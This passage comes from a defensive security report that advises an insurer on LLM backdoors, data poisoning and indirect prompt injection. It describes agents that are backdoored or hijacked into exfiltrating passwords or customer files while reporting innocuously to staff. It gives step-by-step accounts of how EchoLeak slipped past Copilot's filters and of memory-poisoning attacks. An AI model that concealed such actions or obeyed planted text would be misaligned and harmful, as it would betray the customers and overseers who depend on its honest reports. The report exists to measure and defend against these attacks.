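At the document length that Hu and colleagues used, 0.1% of the training data is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues. The two results are compatible. Souly and colleagues varied the dataset's size and found that it hardly mattered for simple behaviours. Hu and colleagues always used 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data determines whether an attack succeeds.

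They also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data, using the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. The smallest was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. This is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents that reliably made models produce gibberish in the earlier study. Here the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and the two studies also differed in the type of trigger and the later training.

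A plausible explanation is that each behaviour needs a roughly constant number of documents, and that the number is much higher for a complex action that must survive further training. In that case, an attacker would need about 500,000 documents whether the provider trained on 100 billion tokens or 10 trillion. If the attacker must instead poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the larger dataset would require 50 million. We can't tell from either study which is right. But the insurer should not assume that a bigger model is safer, because attack success rose with model size in the agent experiments. The largest model in those experiments was still far smaller than the frontier model the insurer rents.

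### Poison in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so a few bad examples can have a large effect. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught a model to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it performed a particular writing task. The task itself activated the behaviour, so no trigger phrase was needed.

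The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. In the most effective version, the chosen content appeared in more than 70% of the relevant outputs for 11 of the 12 models, but the average over all versions was 38.8%. The content rarely appeared in other tasks, and benchmark scores changed by about one percentage point on average. The success rate fell from 34% for texts of 100 words to 12% for texts of 1,000 words.

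A dishonest repair garage could easily have ten claims in the insurer's training data without breaking into any computer. But in *PoisonForge* the attacker also wrote the answers the model learned to give. The garage writes only the claim, while the insurer's staff write the assessment. To teach the model to overpay, the garage would need generous assessments of its past claims, perhaps from a careless or corrupt claims handler. The insurer should protect the assessments at least as carefully as the claims.

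One possible defence is to have another model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, to try to remove triggers and harmful content. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this against five backdoor attacks on four models, giving the rewriting model some similar harmless examples as a guide. The average attack success rate, which measures how often a prompt containing the trigger produced the harmful behaviour, fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. In a timing test, rewriting made the whole process take about 38% longer.

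An attack that still works nearly a third of the time is a serious problem, and these tests covered harmful requests rather than inflated payments. Rewriting could also change a repair cost or an injury in a claim, so the insurer would have to check that the rewritten claims kept the facts right.

### Backdoors inherited from a base model

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, drew wide attention to backdoors that survive later training. The researchers built models that wrote insecure code when a trigger was present, and found that standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. More recent studies have examined the insurer's situation, in which a company fine-tunes someone else's model for an ordinary business purpose.

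*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix software. The researchers gave three models a backdoor that made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in a piece of code. At first, the backdoor worked on every test input that contained the trigger. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples and afterward trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

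They also tested an attacker who trains the model further before releasing it, so that the backdoor becomes stronger and ordinary fine-tuning disturbs it less. This attacker has to know what kind of work the buyer's agent will do but does not need the buyer's data.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
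|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of an ordinary backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. The results for the largest model need some caution because its clean version solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%. A buyer who compared the backdoored version with the published score would probably have noticed that something was wrong. A buyer would not have seen such a drop in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose two backdoored versions both solved 9% of the tasks after all the training, compared with none for the original model.

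Other studies also found that backdoors can survive fine-tuning on clean data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), inputs of a certain length triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model built on a clean base. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in agents also persisted through fine-tuning on entirely clean data. The insurer should therefore not rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a base model.

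### The chance of finding poison in a sample

Some publishers release their training data with the model, but a buyer who reads a random sample of it can easily miss a small number of poisoned documents. Suppose a dataset of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random, or one in every thousand. Each poisoned document then has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 250 are left out is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78%, so the reviewers have about a 22% chance of seeing even one.

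To have a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned document, they would need to read about 120,000. They would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy if it is a page of random characters but might not be if it is a false statement in what looks like a software manual.

Sampling works much better for fine-tuning data. If 10 of 1,010 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one poisoned example. The insurer could also read all 1,010 examples in a few days.

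### Searching a model for its trigger

A company that has the weights can search for the trigger directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well such searches work. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled dangerous messages as safe, and others became negative about a topic or a particular person. The researchers assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

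They first tried gradient search, which starts with a short piece of text and uses the model's own calculations to estimate which changes would make the unwanted behaviour more likely. It makes a change, tests the result and repeats. All three versions failed to find any of the planted triggers and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which work whether or not a model has a backdoor.

A much simpler method, token look-up, did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to around 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack they examined, and in the top three in 17.

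But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger worked. A buyer would have neither advantage. It could test for one-token triggers by trying every token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and a trigger can be much longer than two tokens.

A high score is also not proof of a backdoor. In one model that Hughes and colleagues trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. The researchers could separate many planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks by measuring how each candidate changed the model's internal sensitivity to its input. A model that almost any added word can derail is a poor choice for a buyer even if nobody tampered with it.

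Backdoors that respond to a topic are harder to find with a list of words, but they can also respond to things the attacker didn't intend. One model that researchers trained to react to phrases referring to Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A tester who tries several examples from a category may therefore find the backdoor without guessing the exact name.

### Making a model reveal its poisoning data

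Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs no list of candidates and no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The method has three main stages:

1. The scanner gives the model only the hidden markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets it generate text under 510 different settings. Some of this text may repeat the poisoned examples.
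2. It looks for fragments that recur in the generated text.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and watches the model's internal calculations and its output. A trigger tends to have little connection with the rest of the prompt, makes the output more uniform, and changes what the model writes. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can often activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

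According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor with a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft, which developed the scanner, recommends using it alongside other defences in its summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it cannot scan a model that the buyer can reach only over the internet.

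Triggers based on meaning are particularly hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model generate text freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to such a trigger, but their methods succeeded on toy examples and failed in more realistic settings.

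### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A company that fine-tunes a model has an advantage over other buyers because it can compare the result with the original. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to find the kind of poison that *PoisonForge* studied. The method compares the two models' next-word predictions on 141 types of writing task, then collects responses from both models on the three types where the predictions differ most. It raises an alarm if a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a task and never in the base model's.

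The researchers tested the method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and it identified the right task for 56 of them. In many of the models it missed, the poisoning had not worked well. Among the 53 models where the chosen content appeared in at least 60% of responses, the method identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. But when the researchers removed the poisoned task from the 141 candidates, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

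This audit uses only the models' outputs and the probabilities of the most likely next words, so a company could also apply it to a fine-tuned model hosted by a provider that supplies those probabilities. But it is of little use against a backdoor inherited from the base model, because comparing the two models might show no difference.

Another approach is to search the fine-tuned weights for the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a fixed procedure found the exact trigger in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors. When the attacker disguised the backdoor, the procedure failed on the same two models under several forms of disguise, identifying a neighbouring word instead of the trigger. These results are promising, but serious attackers are likely to adapt to any detection method that becomes popular.

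Experiments by Li and colleagues give a further reason to combine methods. A defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage, and its success also depended on the model.

### Testing the insurer's claims model

The insurer has its claims model's weights, the fine-tuning data and the base model, so it can use most of these methods. It should start with the data. Staff can group the past claims by garage, doctor and claims handler, and look for groups with unusually generous assessments. They should read those claims in full, together with a random sample of the rest.

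Next, the insurer can adapt token look-up to its own business. It does not know what trigger an attacker would choose, but it knows an attacker would want higher payments. It can draw candidate triggers from the names of garages, clinics, towns and lawyers in its records. The security team takes 100 ordinary claims and runs each one through the model once for each garage, changing only the garage's name. With 500 garages, this takes 50,000 runs, which is manageable for a model on the insurer's own computers.

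If the rest of the claim stays the same, the garage's name should hardly affect the recommended payment. If one garage's name consistently raises it, the team should look at the underlying claims before accusing anyone, because the model may have learned from honest records that the garage does expensive work. The team can also fine-tune a second copy of the base model without that garage's claims. If the effect disappears, the fine-tuning data probably caused it; otherwise, the base model is the more likely source.

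This test will miss a trigger that is not on the list or that requires two conditions at once, such as a certain garage and a certain type of damage. The team should also run a trigger scanner on both the base model and the fine-tuned model. A clean result would be mildly reassuring about fixed trigger phrases but would be little evidence against backdoors that respond to a topic.

### Testing the insurer's rented model

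The insurer cannot scan its rented model's weights or inspect its training data, but it can test the model's behaviour by changing one detail of an input at a time. *SilentCall* (2026) shows why these tests should record the agent's actions as well as its answers. The researchers built an agent that behaved normally unless the system date was in 2026. In that year it still did its normal work, but it also made an extra tool call that sent out passwords or keys.

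The insurer can set up a copy of its email agent with invented customer files and no outside connections. It can then run the same set of emails with different dates, senders, languages and lengths, and compare the lists of tool calls. An unexplained extra call is a strong warning. Language models naturally vary their answers, so a small change in the wording of a reply is usually weak evidence of poisoning.

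Only the provider can run the tests that need the weights, so the insurer should ask it how it screens web pages before pretraining, who can change its fine-tuning data, and whether it searches finished models for triggers. The insurer should also ask for a fixed version of the model and repeat its own tests when the version changes. The answers will not prove that the model is clean, but if the provider cannot describe any checks, the insurer has reason to restrict what the model may do.

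Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. A poisoned agent eventually has to attempt the harmful action, whatever the trigger is. The insurer can check each action before it takes effect and require a person to approve the risky ones.

### What to do when suspicion remains

Suppose the claims model recommends unusually high payments for one garage, and the team cannot find an innocent explanation. The insurer should first stop the model's output from influencing payments and return those claims to human handlers. It should keep the weights, the training data and the records of the model's inputs and outputs, because retraining the model without saving them could destroy the evidence. The team can then vary the details of the suspicious claims to find out which ones cause the high recommendations.

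The insurer should not try to repair the model and return it to use. Further fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor without removing it. Storing the weights at lower precision barely helped in Halloran and Bhatt's tests, reducing average attack success only from 74.6% to 71.5%. When Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of their models, this weakened some backdoors but also reduced general ability, and a backdoor that made models negative became more active when they deleted 90%.

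A paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics proposes a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. But a company that never found the trigger would have no reliable way to confirm that the removal had worked.

It is safer to start again with a different base model from a publisher whose signature the insurer can verify, and to fine-tune it on data that staff have checked. The new base should not be derived from the old one, because a derivative could contain the same backdoor. The insurer should also review payments that the old model influenced, starting with the suspected garage, and report its findings to the old model's publisher and the hub.

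The insurer can send the rented model's provider the inputs that produced the strange behaviour and ask it to investigate. In the meantime, the insurer can switch to another provider's model or remove the email agent's ability to open files and send messages. Staff could keep using the model for questions about policies if they check important answers against the original documents.

Often the evidence will be weaker, such as a scanner warning that nobody can reproduce. The insurer might then keep the claims model but have a second model from another publisher assess the same claims, and send any claim on which the two differ widely to a person. This would catch many backdoors that entered through the first model's fine-tuning data, if the second model was not trained on that data too. It is less reliable against poisoned web pages, because both publishers may have pretrained their models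 on the same pages.

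## Measuring how easily text can hijack an agent

Poisoning a model requires some influence over its training, but an indirect prompt injection only requires getting a working agent to read the attacker's text. The insurer's email agent reads messages from anyone who knows its address. The insurer cannot rule out a successful injection, but it can estimate how often injections would succeed and use that estimate to decide what the agent may do.

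### One message's path through the email agent

Suppose an attacker emails the insurer a question about windscreen cover. Below the question is a paragraph that looks like a notice from the insurer's compliance department, asking for another policyholder's file to go out with the reply. A successful attack proceeds as follows:

1. The software that runs the agent fetches the message through the mail tool server.
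2. The software adds the message to the model's context, the text that the model receives at each step. The context already contains the system prompt and a list of available tools.
3. The model generates its next action. Normally it would request the sender's file, but here it also requests the other policyholder's file.
4. The file server checks the agent's access key, which is valid for every customer, and returns the file. The contents enter the context as more text.
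5. The model requests a reply containing those contents, and the mail server sends it.
6. The agent reports to staff that it answered a question about windscreen cover.

The attacker stole no password and ran no malicious software, and both tool servers worked correctly. A conventional security product might not detect the attack, since the agent routinely opens files and sends mail. The model's error occurs at step 3, but it causes no harm until the tool servers carry out the model's requests.

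### Why escaping has no exact counterpart

Database injection usually relies on a special character, such as a quotation mark, that ends the data early. Programmers can prevent this by escaping special characters, which means marking them so that the database treats them as ordinary text. Parameterised queries, which send commands and data separately, are more reliable.

Both fixes depend on a fixed grammar that separates commands from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that language models have no such separation. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and an instruction can be an ordinary English sentence with no special character to escape.

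Developers can still remove text that imitates the hidden markers between messages, but the large public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed suggests that this would not help much. Attempts that used fake markers or similar syntax succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for attempts that argued that there was a legitimate reason to take the harmful action. The comparison is rough because many attempts combined several strategies.

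David C thinks it is worth tagging outside text and training models to give it less authority, but warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. The article also warns against products that promise to "stop" prompt injection. It recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging.

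OpenAI has similarly written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in Fortune (2025). These arguments concern current models and do not rule out designing one that keeps instructions and data apart. They also do not establish how often attacks succeed, which can differ enormously between models.

### How long planted text lasts

Text planted in an email normally affects only the task in which the agent reads it, because the software discards the context when the task ends. The text could affect a later task if the agent rereads the conversation.

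Text planted in a retrieval store stays there until someone deletes both the document and its entry in the search index. It has no effect until a question matches it, so attackers write it to resemble the questions they expect. In *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues, five planted texts per question produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time, even in a database of millions of texts. The insurer's store includes outside documents, such as repairers' price lists. If the insurer logs which passages the model received for each answer, staff can trace a strange answer to its source.

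Planted text can do more harm when an agent saves it to memory. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and the software may add these notes to the context regardless of what the user asks. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which planted text made ChatGPT save malicious instructions to its long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. Removing the original text would not have ended the attack, because the instructions remained in memory.

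The insurer's agent could have this problem even without a memory feature. If it saves a summary of each message in the customer's file, and a summary repeats a planted instruction, the agent will read that instruction again whenever it opens the file. After an attack, staff therefore need to delete the message and everything the agent wrote while the planted text was in its context. This is much easier if each note records the message it came from.

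### EchoLeak and later cases

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. An attacker could use the flaw to steal company data by sending one email. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Researchers at the startup Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before they published their findings in June 2025.

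The email stayed in the victim's mailbox until the victim asked Copilot a question on a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the email along with genuine company documents. Instructions in the email made the model take sensitive information from its context and put it in the web address of an image. When the victim's browser tried to display the image, it sent the address containing that information to the attacker.

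Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps, but each had a gap. A filter looked for injected instructions, but the attacker could evade it by writing the email as if to a human reader and never mentioning AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. EchoLeak is strong evidence that such an attack can work on a major commercial product, but it doesn't show that criminals have used it, since Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

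In 2026, OpenAI's testers hijacked Vendy, an agent in daily use that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, got Vendy to cut its prices, cancel someone else's order, and sell goods worth over $100 for 50 cents.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools to target agents. But MITRE's July 2026 catalogue still rated indirect injection as demonstrated by researchers rather than used in real attacks, so incident records are a poor basis for estimating the insurer's risk, and deliberate tests provide better evidence.

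### The Gray Swan competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe one of the largest such tests, a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with support from model providers and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. Gray Swan published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

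The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 in which an agent used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 in which it wrote code, and 8 in which it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to insert text, such as a product review or a comment in a file. It also specified a harmful action related to the task. For example, if a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, the harmful action might be posting a one-star review instead.

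In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. The tool judge was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool calls with the target call. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the answer gave no sign of the injection or the harmful action. This matters because most users read only the final answer. Seven scenarios used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt judge.

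Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of these results. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the remaining 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

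The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the ones the insurer should care about, because if its agent emails a medical report to a stranger, the harm is done even if the agent admits it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but only about half of those attempts also satisfied the prompt judge. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the attempts with the harmful action also satisfied the judge, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all attempts.

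Other features of the contest made the attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. An outsider attacking the insurer would have to guess which tools the agent has and how the insurer names its files. The organisers also turned off most models' extended reasoning and asked providers to switch off guardrails, the filters that inspect a model's inputs and outputs. But each attack had only one chance to influence the agent, while a real attacker could build up an exchange over several emails.

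Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to one-step attacks of this kind. That seems too strong, since more skilled attackers might have succeeded more often. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on a small group.

### Attacks that work on several models

The organisers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5.

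Some attacks worked in new settings with hardly any changes. One template, which presented the agent's task as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

This means an attacker does not need access to the insurer's email agent to develop an attack, because anyone can rent the same model and practise on it. It also means that switching to another provider's model after an attack may not help if the new model is less robust.

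When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again. A single failed test therefore does not show that an attack is harmless.

### Results for newer models

Providers have since released much more robust models. Many of the figures appear in system cards, where providers describe their safety tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a later set of Gray Swan attacks. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as its most robust model to date on this benchmark.

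OpenAI's newer models are also harder to hijack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has stopped using some of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with five attempts at each. The table gives the share of cases in which attackers succeeded.

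| Model | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts (quoted by Schneier) | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts (OpenAI) | FrontierBreach, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 50.0% |

Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% are not comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both Gray Swan columns with different results, so the two tests probably used different attacks or settings. The FrontierBreach figures have wide margins of error, at 7.6% plus or minus 3.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% plus or minus 4.2 for Opus 5. They don't show a difference between those two models, but they do show that both differ from Kimi K3.1 Pro. PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates against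 leading models, so it has an interest in finding attacks that work.

Tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5.6 Luna (2.94%) than against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%). In the Gray Swan results that Schneier quotes, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts far more often against Luna (43.9%) than against Sol (20.0%).

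How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent does. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The later Opus 4.8 was less safe in coding. VentureBeat reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker, one that revises its attacks in response to the defence, succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

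The most encouraging result is from web browsing, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, about 2.3% of those situations could be vulnerable and the test would still have a 5% chance of finding none. The insurer's agent reads email and opens customer files, so it needs its own test anyway.

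### From a success rate to a risk

Even a 0.5% success rate matters, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 460 attempts at a 0.5% rate, or 26 at 8.5%.

Attempts are not really independent, so the formula can be far off. The next table compares its predictions, calculated from single-attempt rates, with published measurements. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a separate Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

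| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

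The formula overestimates the risk in every row, probably because a single-attempt rate averages over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 47% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is 4.7%, but even a hundred attempts per scenario would succeed in only that one scenario, so the measured rate would level off at 10%. For the insurer, a low average can hide one task in which its agent is almost defenceless.

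The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn. In the Gray Swan contest, successes against several models rose sharply at certain points, possibly when participants found a reusable strategy. An attacker who has practised on a rented copy of the insurer's model might send only one email, and that email might have a better than even chance of working. The 0.5% rate covers all attempts in the contest, including early failures of a kind the insurer would never see.

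The insurer also needs to estimate how many attacks it will face. Suppose its agent reads 2,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 contains an injection, which makes 73 injections a year. If each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 31%. If each has an 8.5% chance, it is over 99%. If the attackers have practised and half their messages work, the insurer should expect about 36 successes. The number of attacks in this example is invented, and the insurer has no good way to predict the real one. But the calculation shows that attackers' preparation can matter more than the difference between two models on a benchmark.

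To assess the risk, the insurer must consider both the probability that an attack succeeds and how much a successful attack would cost. That cost depends on the files the agent can open and the actions it can take.

### Testing the insurer's own agent

The insurer should test the complete agent, with its real system prompt, tools and guardrails, because testing the model alone would miss weaknesses in the connecting software. The tests should run in a copy of the insurer's systems that contains only invented customers and cannot send mail outside the company. The Gray Swan scenarios are a good pattern for these tests.

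The security team writes scenarios by listing the agent's ordinary tasks and asking what an attacker would want from each. About 20 scenarios would cover the email agent reasonably well. The harmful action should resemble the agent's normal work, since a request to forward a file is harder for the model to recognise as an attack than a bizarre request.

The team then lists the injection points, meaning every place where outside text can reach the model, including attachments, retrieved documents and notes the agent saved earlier. It should test each separately, because the agent may treat an instruction in an attachment differently from the same instruction in an email.

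| Ordinary task | Where the team plants the text | Harmful action | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about cover | Body of the email | Sending another customer's file | The invented file appears in an outgoing message |
| Summarise a repair estimate | Attached document | Changing the customer's bank details | The record differs from its original version |
| Explain a policy exclusion | Document in the retrieval store | Giving false advice | The reply contradicts the policy |
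| Handle a follow-up message | Note saved during an earlier task | Closing a complaint unanswered | The complaint disappears from the staff's queue |

**Success criteria.** Wherever possible, a program should check the logs and records to decide whether an attack succeeded, as the contest's tool judge did. The team should count every harmful action and record separately whether the agent concealed it, since concealment affects how long an attack might go unnoticed. It should also record partial successes, such as when the agent opens the wrong file but doesn't send it.

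Every scenario needs a control run without planted text. If the agent sometimes sends the wrong file in that run too, the insurer has a problem other than injection. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) likewise recommends changing one variable at a time, and also recommends using adaptive attacks. The team should also check that the agent still completes its ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses everything would pass any injection test.

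**Attackers.** Published attacks are a convenient start but a weak test. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, chosen because they worked on none of the closed models in the contest. The insurer learns very little if its rented model resists them. It needs testers who read the agent's responses and revise their attacks. Anthropic finds that human researchers consistently discover more creative attacks than automated systems do, but automated tools can then produce many variations of what the humans find.

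With 20 scenarios, testers might write 15 attacks for each and run every attack five times, for a total of 1,500 runs. They should report the share of runs that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. The second figure is usually more informative, and testers should individually examine each scenario in which an attack worked.

If no attack succeeds, the team can divide three by the number of independent attempts to get a rough upper limit on the true success rate, with 95% confidence. For 300 different attacks, the limit is 1%. The five repetitions of each attack do not count as extra attempts, because they reuse the same text. Attacks by the same tester also tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. The limit applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

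**Retesting.** The team should keep its successful attacks and rerun them whenever the model, system prompt, tools or guardrails change. It should also commission new attacks, because a provider may have trained its latest model on the old ones. Resistance to attack can differ even between models in the same product family. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of its automated indirect attacks, while Cross gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol. If both figures come from the same test, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol. An insurer that switched from Astra to Sol without retesting could take on much more risk than it realised.

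Between tests, the agent's logs can provide early warning. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal early attempts before a later one succeeds. If the agent repeatedly requests customer files that do not exist, always after messages from the same sender, that would be a good reason to suspend it and read those messages.

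## Limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do

Since some injections will succeed, the insurer has to limit which files a hijacked email agent can open and where it can send them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the strict goal that once an agent has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to cause a harmful action. Meeting this goal limits what an agent can do, so a company has to decide which tasks it is willing to give up.

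### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out

An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users to avoid it entirely (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

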